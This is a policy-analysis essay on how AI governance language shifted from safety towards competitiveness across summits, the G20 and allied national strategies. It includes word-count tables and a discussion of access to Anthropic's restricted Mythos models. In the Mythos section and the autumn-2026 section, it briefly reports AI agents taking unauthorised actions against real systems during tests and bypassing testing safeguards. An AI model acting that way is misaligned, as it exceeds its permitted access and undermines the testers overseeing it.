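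The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "governance". Governments only "take note" of most of the projects that came out of the summit, such as a charter on spreading access to AI, and taking note commits them to less than agreeing would. The United States, which had objected to multilateralism in Paris, could sign the declaration without giving anything up.

A revised draft of the declaration was circulating among EU member states on 10 February, eight days before the leaders met. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text and contains neither "risk" nor "safety", so it would be wrong to conclude that American negotiators removed the safety language at the summit. American pressure could have come earlier, but India had its own reasons to leave that language out. A country with no leading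 frontier developer gains more from cheap access to AI than from thresholds for other countries' models. Governments at the UN dialogue in Geneva ranked capacity first for much the same reason.

Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, American and Indian developers agreed to share anonymised findings on how people use AI, which would help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and local settings. Both are worth doing, and poor performance outside English is a safety problem too. But neither promise deals with severe harm, whereas at Seoul companies had accepted that they might have to stop developing a model.

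### Chapel Hill

The United States chaired the G20 in 2026 and held a meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. A White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026).

On the second day, the ministers adopted a joint statement calling on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions" (G20, 2026). The statement is weaker than Washington had wanted because it does not rule out new bodies. The ministers also affirmed that consumers will decide which AI models best meet their needs "through free market competition". Competition can help consumers choose products such as translation apps, but it does not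 protect people harmed by someone else's model.

The statement has six parts, on policy, public services, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). None is about the dangers of AI. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that all 20 had agreed after "an enormous amount of work", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

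The ministers also adopted G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these, governments should:

- apply existing sector rules where they can;
- limit new rules to problems that existing law cannot adequately address;
- consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late.

This is close to the argument Australia's Productivity Commission had used against mandatory guardrails. But the principles leave room for a frontier AI law. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said commercial drone delivery, for example, needed new rules because older aviation law was not written for it. An AI agent that breaks into another company's network during a test is at least as new a problem.

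Members did not treat the text as a limit on their own policies. The European Union had begun enforcing its requirements for model developers a month earlier. Three weeks after Chapel Hill, Canada asked its G7 partners for an international body to test models before release. In November, Britain proposed international guardrails for AI through the G20 itself.

The G20's leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, so they have not yet issued a text. The cover of Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists growth, energy and innovation as the themes, with "super intelligence" under innovation. On 4 December a Russian ambassador said negotiators still disagreed over some sections of the draft declaration, according to RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026).

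### Counting the words

A word count is a crude way to check impressions of these texts, but anyone can repeat it. It works as follows:

1. Take the body of the text, without its title or list of signatories, and count the words.
2. Count each chosen word in all its relevant forms. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", and "safe" includes "safety" and "safeguards". "Innovation" excludes "innovative".
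3. Divide by the length and multiply by 1,000, so that short and long texts can be compared.

The Bletchley Declaration, for example, uses "risk" 18 times in 1,135 words, or 15.9 times per 1,000 words. The Seoul row uses the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024).

| Text | Words | Risk | Safe | Catastrophic | Control | Innovation | Growth |
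|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 15.9 | 13.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 682 | 5.9 | 19.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 796 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 916 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| G20 ministers, 2026 | 2,155 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10.7 | 3.7 |

CEPA, a Washington think tank, has written that the New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". A word count confirms this and shows that "safe" and "safeguard" are also absent.

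The Paris statement uses "safe" or "safety" six times, but none of those uses describes anything a dangerous model might do. Two refer to the earlier summits, and the others are passing references, such as saying that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". CSIS wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents in Paris, which is literally wrong but right in substance.

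The dates matter more for judging American influence, because much of the change came before Trump returned to office. Use of "risk" fell by almost two thirds between Bletchley and the Seoul leaders' text, when the Biden administration was helping to build the safety institutes. Use of "innovation" more than doubled at the same point and has hardly changed at the summits since. Its only later jump was in the G20 statement, which came from an American-run meeting about innovation, so the meeting's subject accounts for much of that increase. "Risk" and "safety" disappeared completely only after Trump returned to office.

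### What the count misses

Some of the figures are fragile. In Paris "risk" appeared once, so a second use would have doubled the rate.

The apparent rise of "safe" in Seoul is mostly due to how the word was counted. Four of the 13 uses are in names, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and one is "safeguards". Without those five, the rate is 11.7, slightly below the Bletchley rate of 12.3 after the same correction.

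Different words can also express the same idea. The statement by ministers in Seoul, which the Australian government reproduced, has the most specific language on loss of control of any of these texts. It describes models that evade human oversight but never uses "control" or "catastrophic", so a count of those two words would be zero, as it would for the New Delhi declaration. It does use "risk" more than 20 times. Comparing only leaders' declarations would therefore exaggerate how much the language had weakened by May 2024.

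"Secure", "security" and related words replaced "safe", so counting only "safe" misses this change. They appear 1.8 times per 1,000 words in the Bletchley Declaration, 4.4 in the New Delhi text and 6.5 in the G20 statement. The only two uses in the Bletchley Declaration are "food security" and "cybersecurity".

The change is clearer in a stock phrase than in the totals. In Seoul and Paris, governments wanted AI that was "safe, secure and trustworthy". In New Delhi they wanted it "secure, trustworthy and robust", and in Chapel Hill "secure and trustworthy", a phrase that appears seven times. The later versions drop "safe", and "secure" does not replace it, because a model that its developer has secured well against attackers can still be dangerous.

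British officials had already made the same switch from "safety" to "security". Twycross's letter of July 2025 promised a law that would fit a global approach to "AI security". But the British institute kept studying loss of control after its name change, so the new wording does not prove that its safety work stopped.

Counts of "safety" and "security" in English translations of Chinese texts also depend on the translator, because *anquan* can mean either. A comparison of Chinese and British texts in English would partly measure translators' habits.

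Finally, the count does not include laws. The EU and Japan look the same in the table because both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But when the EU endorsed it, its AI Act obliged developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models, and a developer that ignored severe risks could face a heavy fine. Japan's AI law carries no penalties. CEPA is right that few countries are rushing to copy the EU's Act, but the Act applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe whether or not their governments copy it.

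### National strategies

A government writes its own strategy without having to satisfy Iran, Israel and 85 other countries, so a strategy is better evidence of its priorities than a summit text. But rates per 1,000 words are a poor way to measure strategies. A 30,000-word strategy could use "risk" 32 times in a 2,000-word chapter on frontier risk and nowhere else. The chapter's rate would match the Bletchley Declaration's, but the whole document's rate would be 1.1, below the Paris statement's. A more useful test is whether a strategy names any severe harm and what the government promises to do about it.

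By that test, Japan's language strengthened between its first plan and its second, which added references to biological weapons and AI agents that hack on their own. China's domestic safety framework has become more specific every year, unlike the Action Plan China offered the world. A government can therefore appear worried or relaxed depending on which document one reads.

South Korea and Australia both put growth first in their national plans. South Korea's plan is misleading on its own because a separate law covers the most powerful models. Australia has no such law, so its plan reflects its policy more accurately.

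US policy has been more mixed than officials' speeches suggest. The 2025 plan attacked regulation but also called for security tests of frontier models, and by December 2026 the White House was asking companies for safeguards against one kind of loss of control.

In Britain and Canada, the franker language came mostly from ministers and officials rather than from strategies. Canada published its strategy two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, but its main themes were still public trust and adoption. Canada's AI minister did not speak openly about loss of control until November. Britain's strongest official warning is a letter to the prime minister from the directors of its testing institute. The letter is easier to forget than a strategy would be, and neither country has yet turned these warnings into a legal duty on frontier developers.

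## Why did allied governments turn towards competitiveness?

Most allied governments turned towards competitiveness because their own economies were growing slowly, and several had started before Donald Trump returned to office. American pressure had its clearest effect in Britain and Canada, where people in the governing parties cited the US position as a reason not to regulate AI. Dependence on American models mattered more in 2026, after the US government cut foreigners off from two of them.

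### Four explanations

There are four possible reasons why a government might be talking less about severe harm from AI and more about growth, and each would leave different evidence.

- *American pressure.* If a government feared tariffs or wanted a trade deal, it should have dropped the rules that Washington attacked, soon after the attack. Some officials should have admitted the reason.
- *Dependence.* If a government needed American models, chips and early access for its testers, it should have avoided putting duties on American developers even when nobody had threatened it.
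- *Weak growth at home.* The change should have begun before January 2025, and the cuts should mostly have helped domestic companies.
- *DeepSeek.* If the Chinese company's cheap and capable model was the cause, the change should have begun in late January 2025, and governments should have spent more on AI of their own.

These reasons can reinforce one another. For example, a country with a stagnant economy has more to lose from a tariff. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, cites Mario Draghi's report on the European economy, the new Trump administration and DeepSeek as reasons why the EU, the US and China changed position after 2024.

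### Tariffs and technology deals

In February 2025 Trump told his officials to consider tariffs against countries whose taxes and regulations targeted American technology companies. That August he threatened tariffs, and limits on chip exports, against any country with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. He mostly complained about taxes on digital sales and the EU's laws on online platforms, and rarely about frontier AI. The threats worked best on tax. Canada, for example, cancelled its digital tax.

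The US government also lobbied directly against the EU's frontier rules. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several governments to oppose the draft code of practice for developers. The code that the Commission published three months later kept its chapter on severe risks. A March draft had already softened the code's treatment of fundamental rights before the reported letter.

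The technology deals of autumn 2025 were friendlier. Britain signed first, on 18 September, during Trump's state visit. The text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, has four provisions that matter for AI policy:

1. The two governments intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks".
2. Their testing institutes will work together on methods and standards, study what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff.
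3. The deal creates no legal obligations, and either side can leave.
4. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate UK–US trade deal.

The deal's AI section never mentions safety, though its section on nuclear power supports "the highest standards of safety, security and non-proliferation". But the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the British institute's partnership with its American counterpart. A British minister who wanted to protect the institute could now tell sceptics that Trump had endorsed this partnership.

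The fourth provision gave Washington leverage, which it used in December 2025. It paused the technology deal because it was unhappy with the trade talks, reportedly over British food standards and the digital services tax.

British ministers had already been holding back their AI bill for seven months by the time of the US-UK deal, so the deal cannot explain why they shelved it, though it may help explain why they didn't revive it. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the deal could shape British law and regulation for years. However, the deal's preamble describes both countries' regulation as already "pro-innovation", so Britain was promising to continue a policy it had chosen.

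Japan and South Korea signed similar deals on 28 and 29 October 2025, with the same language about "pro-innovation" policy. The Korean deal also promised to ease burdens on technology companies. Two weeks later, South Korea still published the draft decree that set a compute threshold for its frontier safety duties. In a joint trade statement that November, South Korea also promised not to create unnecessary barriers for American digital companies, but the examples were network fees and platform rules, not AI safety rules.

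American pressure therefore did more to protect technology companies from taxes and platform laws than to remove frontier AI rules. But there were few frontier rules to remove, and a threat can also stop a government from writing one, which is hard to detect unless someone admits it.

### Who got the restricted models?

Allied governments depend on American companies for the best models, and their testers need early access to them. CERRE calls Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and similar countries "structurally constrained" because foreign companies hold most of the private power over AI. Amazon and Microsoft were among those that supported the CERRE project, but the description is hard to dispute.

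The restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 showed who could get access and on whose terms.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Access | Terms or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Britain | Tested Mythos Preview before its limited release | Through the AI Security Institute |
| April | Germany | Talks with Anthropic, but no test | Led by its cyber agency |
| May | EU | No Mythos, but access to OpenAI's cyber model | The Commission had asked Anthropic for weeks |
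| About 1 June | EU | Anthropic offered Mythos | |
| 2 June | Japan | Government and some banks gained Mythos | To strengthen cyber defence |
| 12 June | All foreign nationals | Lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | US export control order |
| 26 June | Over 100 US institutions | Regained Mythos 5 | No licence needed for institutions on a government list |
| September | Britain | No early test of Mythos 5.1 | Only selected US organisations had the model |
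| October | Britain | Regained early access to models from three developers | After lobbying by its AI minister |

In the first weeks, Anthropic gave access to Mythos to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also cites a Politico survey of eight European cyber agencies, which found that only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* describes Britain as the only foreign government known to have had the model before that offer. The Commission had more success with OpenAI, which shared its cyber model with the AI Office, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

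The US government's role grew in late May. Japanese finance minister Satsuki Katayama announced that the country's three largest banks would get Mythos within two weeks. The banks had learned this in meetings with US treasury secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo, according to AESOP Academy (2026). Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026) also attributes the early access to American plans. Japan was then one of more than 15 countries included in an expansion of access to about 150 organisations, according to Adnkronos' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026).

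Ten days after that expansion, the US issued an export order on the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). When the commerce department relaxed the order two weeks later, it named more than 100 approved institutions, all in the United States. Their foreign employees could use Mythos 5, but allied governments were not on the list.

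Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated by their new dependence on Washington. It also describes American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. An ally's access may therefore depend on its companies' business ties as well as its own conduct.

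### Did regulation cost anyone access?

The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argues that a national testing law could leave Britain without the best models. The events of 2026 give his argument limited support.

Britain lost access without passing any such law. In September, Anthropic did not let the AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, though the institute had tested Mythos 5 in the summer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) presents this as the company's decision. A month later, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a Telegraph report that the White House had ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British officials.

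Anthropic might also have had its own reasons for withdrawing access. In the institute's tests, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real systems, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber testing as a result. But the White House account better fits how the access was restored. The Trump administration restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. The administration could hardly have done so if Anthropic had withdrawn access for its own reasons.

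Britain had Mythos before the EU and Japan, and existing relationships and Washington's wishes seem to explain this order better than the strictness of their AI laws. A company may well prefer a tester that cannot fine it, as Britain's cannot. But Japan's AI law has no penalties and its institute cannot fine anyone, and Japan still received its offer at about the same time as the EU, which has a binding law.

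The loss of access may still have affected British policy. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations on 22 September that global standards should secure "the transparency and access we need", according to B.T.'s Danish report *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). His institute was then shut out of Mythos 5.1. Since it regained access, ministers have asked for strict international rules, while Reynolds has resisted a testing duty at home. This would fit a fear of another cut-off, although the reported British clause on inspecting foreign AI companies suggests otherwise.

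Dependence has also led governments to spend on their own models. According to an Uppsala University (2026) memo, middle-sized economies can either adopt foreign models and risk losing them, or limit their use and fall behind. The memo proposes that these countries pool their chips, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. Eight days before the export order, the Japanese analysis *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* (Tanabe, 2026) warned of a two-tier system of access.

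South Korea's frontier model programme is based on the same conclusion. France, Germany and the European Commission had planned a non-profit frontier initiative even before Mythos. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) supported it partly because Europe needs secure access to the technology. These projects count as competitiveness policy, but their backers present them as protection against a foreign government's decisions. A government can therefore keep talking about national advantage even after Washington becomes more worried about safety.

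### Weak growth and the Draghi report

Several allied economies were doing badly before Trump's second term. Germany's economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024, for example, and Australia's government had asked its Productivity Commission how to get productivity growing again.

In Europe the main text was the report that Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published on 9 September 2024. He argued that the EU needed up to €800 billion a year in extra investment and that overlapping rules were holding back its technology companies. As an example, he criticised the AI Act for putting extra duties on general-purpose models above a compute threshold that some leading models had already passed.

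Draghi had criticised the EU's frontier AI rules eight weeks before the American election. The EU kept those rules but cut others. By September 2025, he was saying that the AI Act's first rules had caused no major problems, but he wanted a pause before the next stage, which covers high-risk uses. Two months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

His influence is easier to trace than Washington's. AI Central attributes the EU's change of mood to his report and to one on the single market by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. The AI changes were one of ten simplification proposals that the Commission has made since February 2025. The others cover subjects as varied as company sustainability reports and farm subsidies, so the campaign probably didn't begin with American complaints about technology rules.

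Industry lobbying also pushed governments in Europe, Australia and South Korea towards competitiveness. Much of it came from domestic firms that use AI or build products on it. These firms cared more about rules on hiring software or medical devices than about testing whether AI could help make biological weapons, and the cuts governments made fit those priorities.

That explanation fits Britain's planned bill less well, because the bill would have covered only a handful of frontier developers, most of them American, and would have cost ordinary British businesses almost nothing. Ministers feared that the developers would invest elsewhere, so in Britain the domestic argument is hard to separate from the American one.

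### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 matched some of the best American models on reasoning tasks, and DeepSeek had trained the model it was built on for far less than its rivals seemed to be spending. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

The two events fell on the same day, so their timing cannot separate DeepSeek's effect from Trump's. Governments' later actions are more useful evidence, because a government reacting mainly to Trump would have tried to please American companies, while one reacting mainly to DeepSeek would have tried to build more AI itself.

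Allied governments announced large AI investments in February 2025. On 10 February President Emmanuel Macron, with €109 billion of investment to announce, told a summit in Paris that France and Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world" on regulation. The next day Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, told the summit that the AI race was far from over and launched a €200 billion investment plan. Six days later, South Korea said it would obtain 10,000 advanced chips within the year. Plans this large take longer to prepare than the three weeks between the release of DeepSeek's R1 model and the summit, so DeepSeek can only have made them more urgent or easier to defend.

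Governments also restricted DeepSeek because they were worried about users' data and security. Italy's data protection authority blocked its app at the end of January, Australia banned it from government devices in February, and South Korea suspended new downloads. These governments were willing to act against a foreign AI company when they saw a risk, at least when the company was Chinese.

DeepSeek seems to have changed how much governments spent on AI more than how they regulated it. It showed how much a company could do with less computation, which should have weakened compute thresholds more than any other rule. But the EU did not change its threshold, and South Korea adopted a higher one ten months later.

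### Which decisions came first?

The table below shows when the main decisions were made relative to 20 January 2025. Its last column records whether anyone in office or in the governing party publicly linked the decision to the United States, on or off the record.

| Date | Government | Decision | Known link to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Japan | Ruling party wants the most "AI-friendly" country | None |
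| 9 September 2024 | EU | Draghi publishes his report | None |
| September 2024 | South Korea | President aims for the top three in AI | None |
| 8 November 2024 | EU | Leaders call for a "simplification revolution" | None |
| Late December 2024 | Japan | Draft report favours a light law | None |
| 26 December 2024 | South Korea | Parliament passes binding duties | None |
| 6 January 2025 | Canada | AI bill lapses | None |
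| 13 January 2025 | Britain | Growth plan for AI | None |
| **20 January 2025** | **US and China** | **Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases R1** | |
| February 2025 | Britain | Ministers hold back the AI bill | Unnamed Labour sources cited Trump |
| 11 February 2025 | EU | Commission gives up the liability directive | Its digital chief denied one |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain | Renames its safety institute | None |
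| 28 May 2025 | Japan | Passes a law without penalties | None |
| June 2025 | Canada | AI minister argues against regulating alone | He cited the US and China |
| November 2025 | South Korea | Announces a grace period on fines | Only "international trends" |
| 19 November 2025 | EU | Proposes to delay high-risk rules | None |
| 2 December 2025 | Australia | Drops its mandatory guardrails | None |

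Eight decisions came before Trump took office and eight came after. Six of the early ones were part of the turn towards competitiveness, including the European and Japanese decisions from which most later policy followed. The exceptions were South Korea's law of December 2024, which moved towards regulation, and Canada's bill, which lapsed because the prime minister resigned.

However, the test depends on which date is used. Trump won the election on 5 November 2024, and governments could have begun adjusting the next day. Five of the eight early decisions came between the election and the inauguration. EU leaders issued their declaration three days after the vote, but they had been considering Draghi's report for two months. Japan's study group had started work in August, and the British government had commissioned its growth plan in July. These dates make it unlikely that Trump was the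 original cause.

The early decisions mostly set goals and plans. Apart from the lapsed Canadian bill, the cuts to laws and planned laws all came after January 2025. American policy may have made these cuts easier, because a government that dropped an AI safety law no longer risked the embarrassment of being out of step with Washington.

Witnesses named the United States as a reason for only two of the decisions, and in one of those cases they were anonymous. Governments rarely admit to giving in to an ally, so some influence must be missing from the last column. But the lack of a witness is not in itself evidence of influence, because then no government could ever prove that it had acted for its own reasons.

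### Who spoke first in autumn 2026?

In September 2026, allied governments became more worried about frontier risk before Washington did, which suggests they were not taking their language from Washington.

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call for control of frontier AI. The President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. The signatories included von der Leyen and the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Spain, according to The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026). They said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They also wanted mandatory testing of frontier models, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and asked the UN to explore an international body to set standards.

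The next day Burnham told the UN he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes him as offering Britain as an honest broker. On 28 September Narayan said the risks had grown and countries had to build their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Trump signed the White House Accord the following day.

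The allies also asked for more than Washington did. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define their own oversight. The leaders' call sought duties that companies could not define for themselves.

Washington did move first on one subject, models with strong cyber abilities. Trump's June order set up reviews of them three months before the leaders' call. Japan's second plan followed in July, but Mythos had prompted both the order and the plan.

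The same warnings and incidents probably prompted politicians in every country to speak at the same time. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, which matches what happened at Hugging Face in July. That month, staff from several leading developers also asked Washington to support an international effort to "pace" AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. In September the companies themselves warned that their systems could endanger humanity. Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) discusses what they stood to gain from saying so, but the warnings gave politicians a reason to speak whatever the companies' motives.

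Allied leaders had other motives too. Australia signed a call for mandatory testing nine months after dropping its own plan for it, which it has not revived. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was campaigning for Australia to hold a UN Security Council seat in 2029 and 2030, and cited the country's work on AI risks in his pitch. Finland, which also signed, is a candidate for the same group of seats. Signing did not put either country at odds with its own AI companies.

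On 9 November, governments, researchers and companies met for Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety. They made voluntary pledges to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA said the call was weak. On paper, it goes further than the White House Accord, which contains no shutdown promise. Microsoft signed the call but not the accord. No law enforces either agreement.

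### Which explanation fits which country?

| Government | Best explanation | What else mattered | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Weak growth | DeepSeek, for spending | American threats may have sped up the cuts |
| Japan | Low use of AI and weak investment at home | Dependence, from spring 2026 | It signed a "pro-innovation" deal with Washington |
| South Korea | Ambition to build its own AI industry | Dependence, from June 2026 | Its ministry cited "international trends" |
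| Australia | Weak productivity | Little else that officials mentioned | It acted last, when a retreat was easiest |
| Britain | Fear of losing investment, together with American pressure | Dependence, especially since September 2026 | The witnesses on Trump were anonymous |
| Canada | The American position | The old bill had few friends | The bill lapsed before Trump took office |

Britain is the hardest case to explain because every reason except DeepSeek favoured holding back the AI bill. Ministers wanted American investment and good relations with Trump, and they needed American models for their institute. Removing any one of these reasons might not have saved the bill. But weak growth alone does not explain the delay, because growth was already weak when ministers promised the bill.

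Canada's reason is the easiest to test. If Congress passed a law on frontier developers, half of the Canadian AI minister's argument against regulating alone would no longer apply. If Canada still proposed no law of its own, that would show the American position had been an excuse for a choice the Canadian government preferred anyway.
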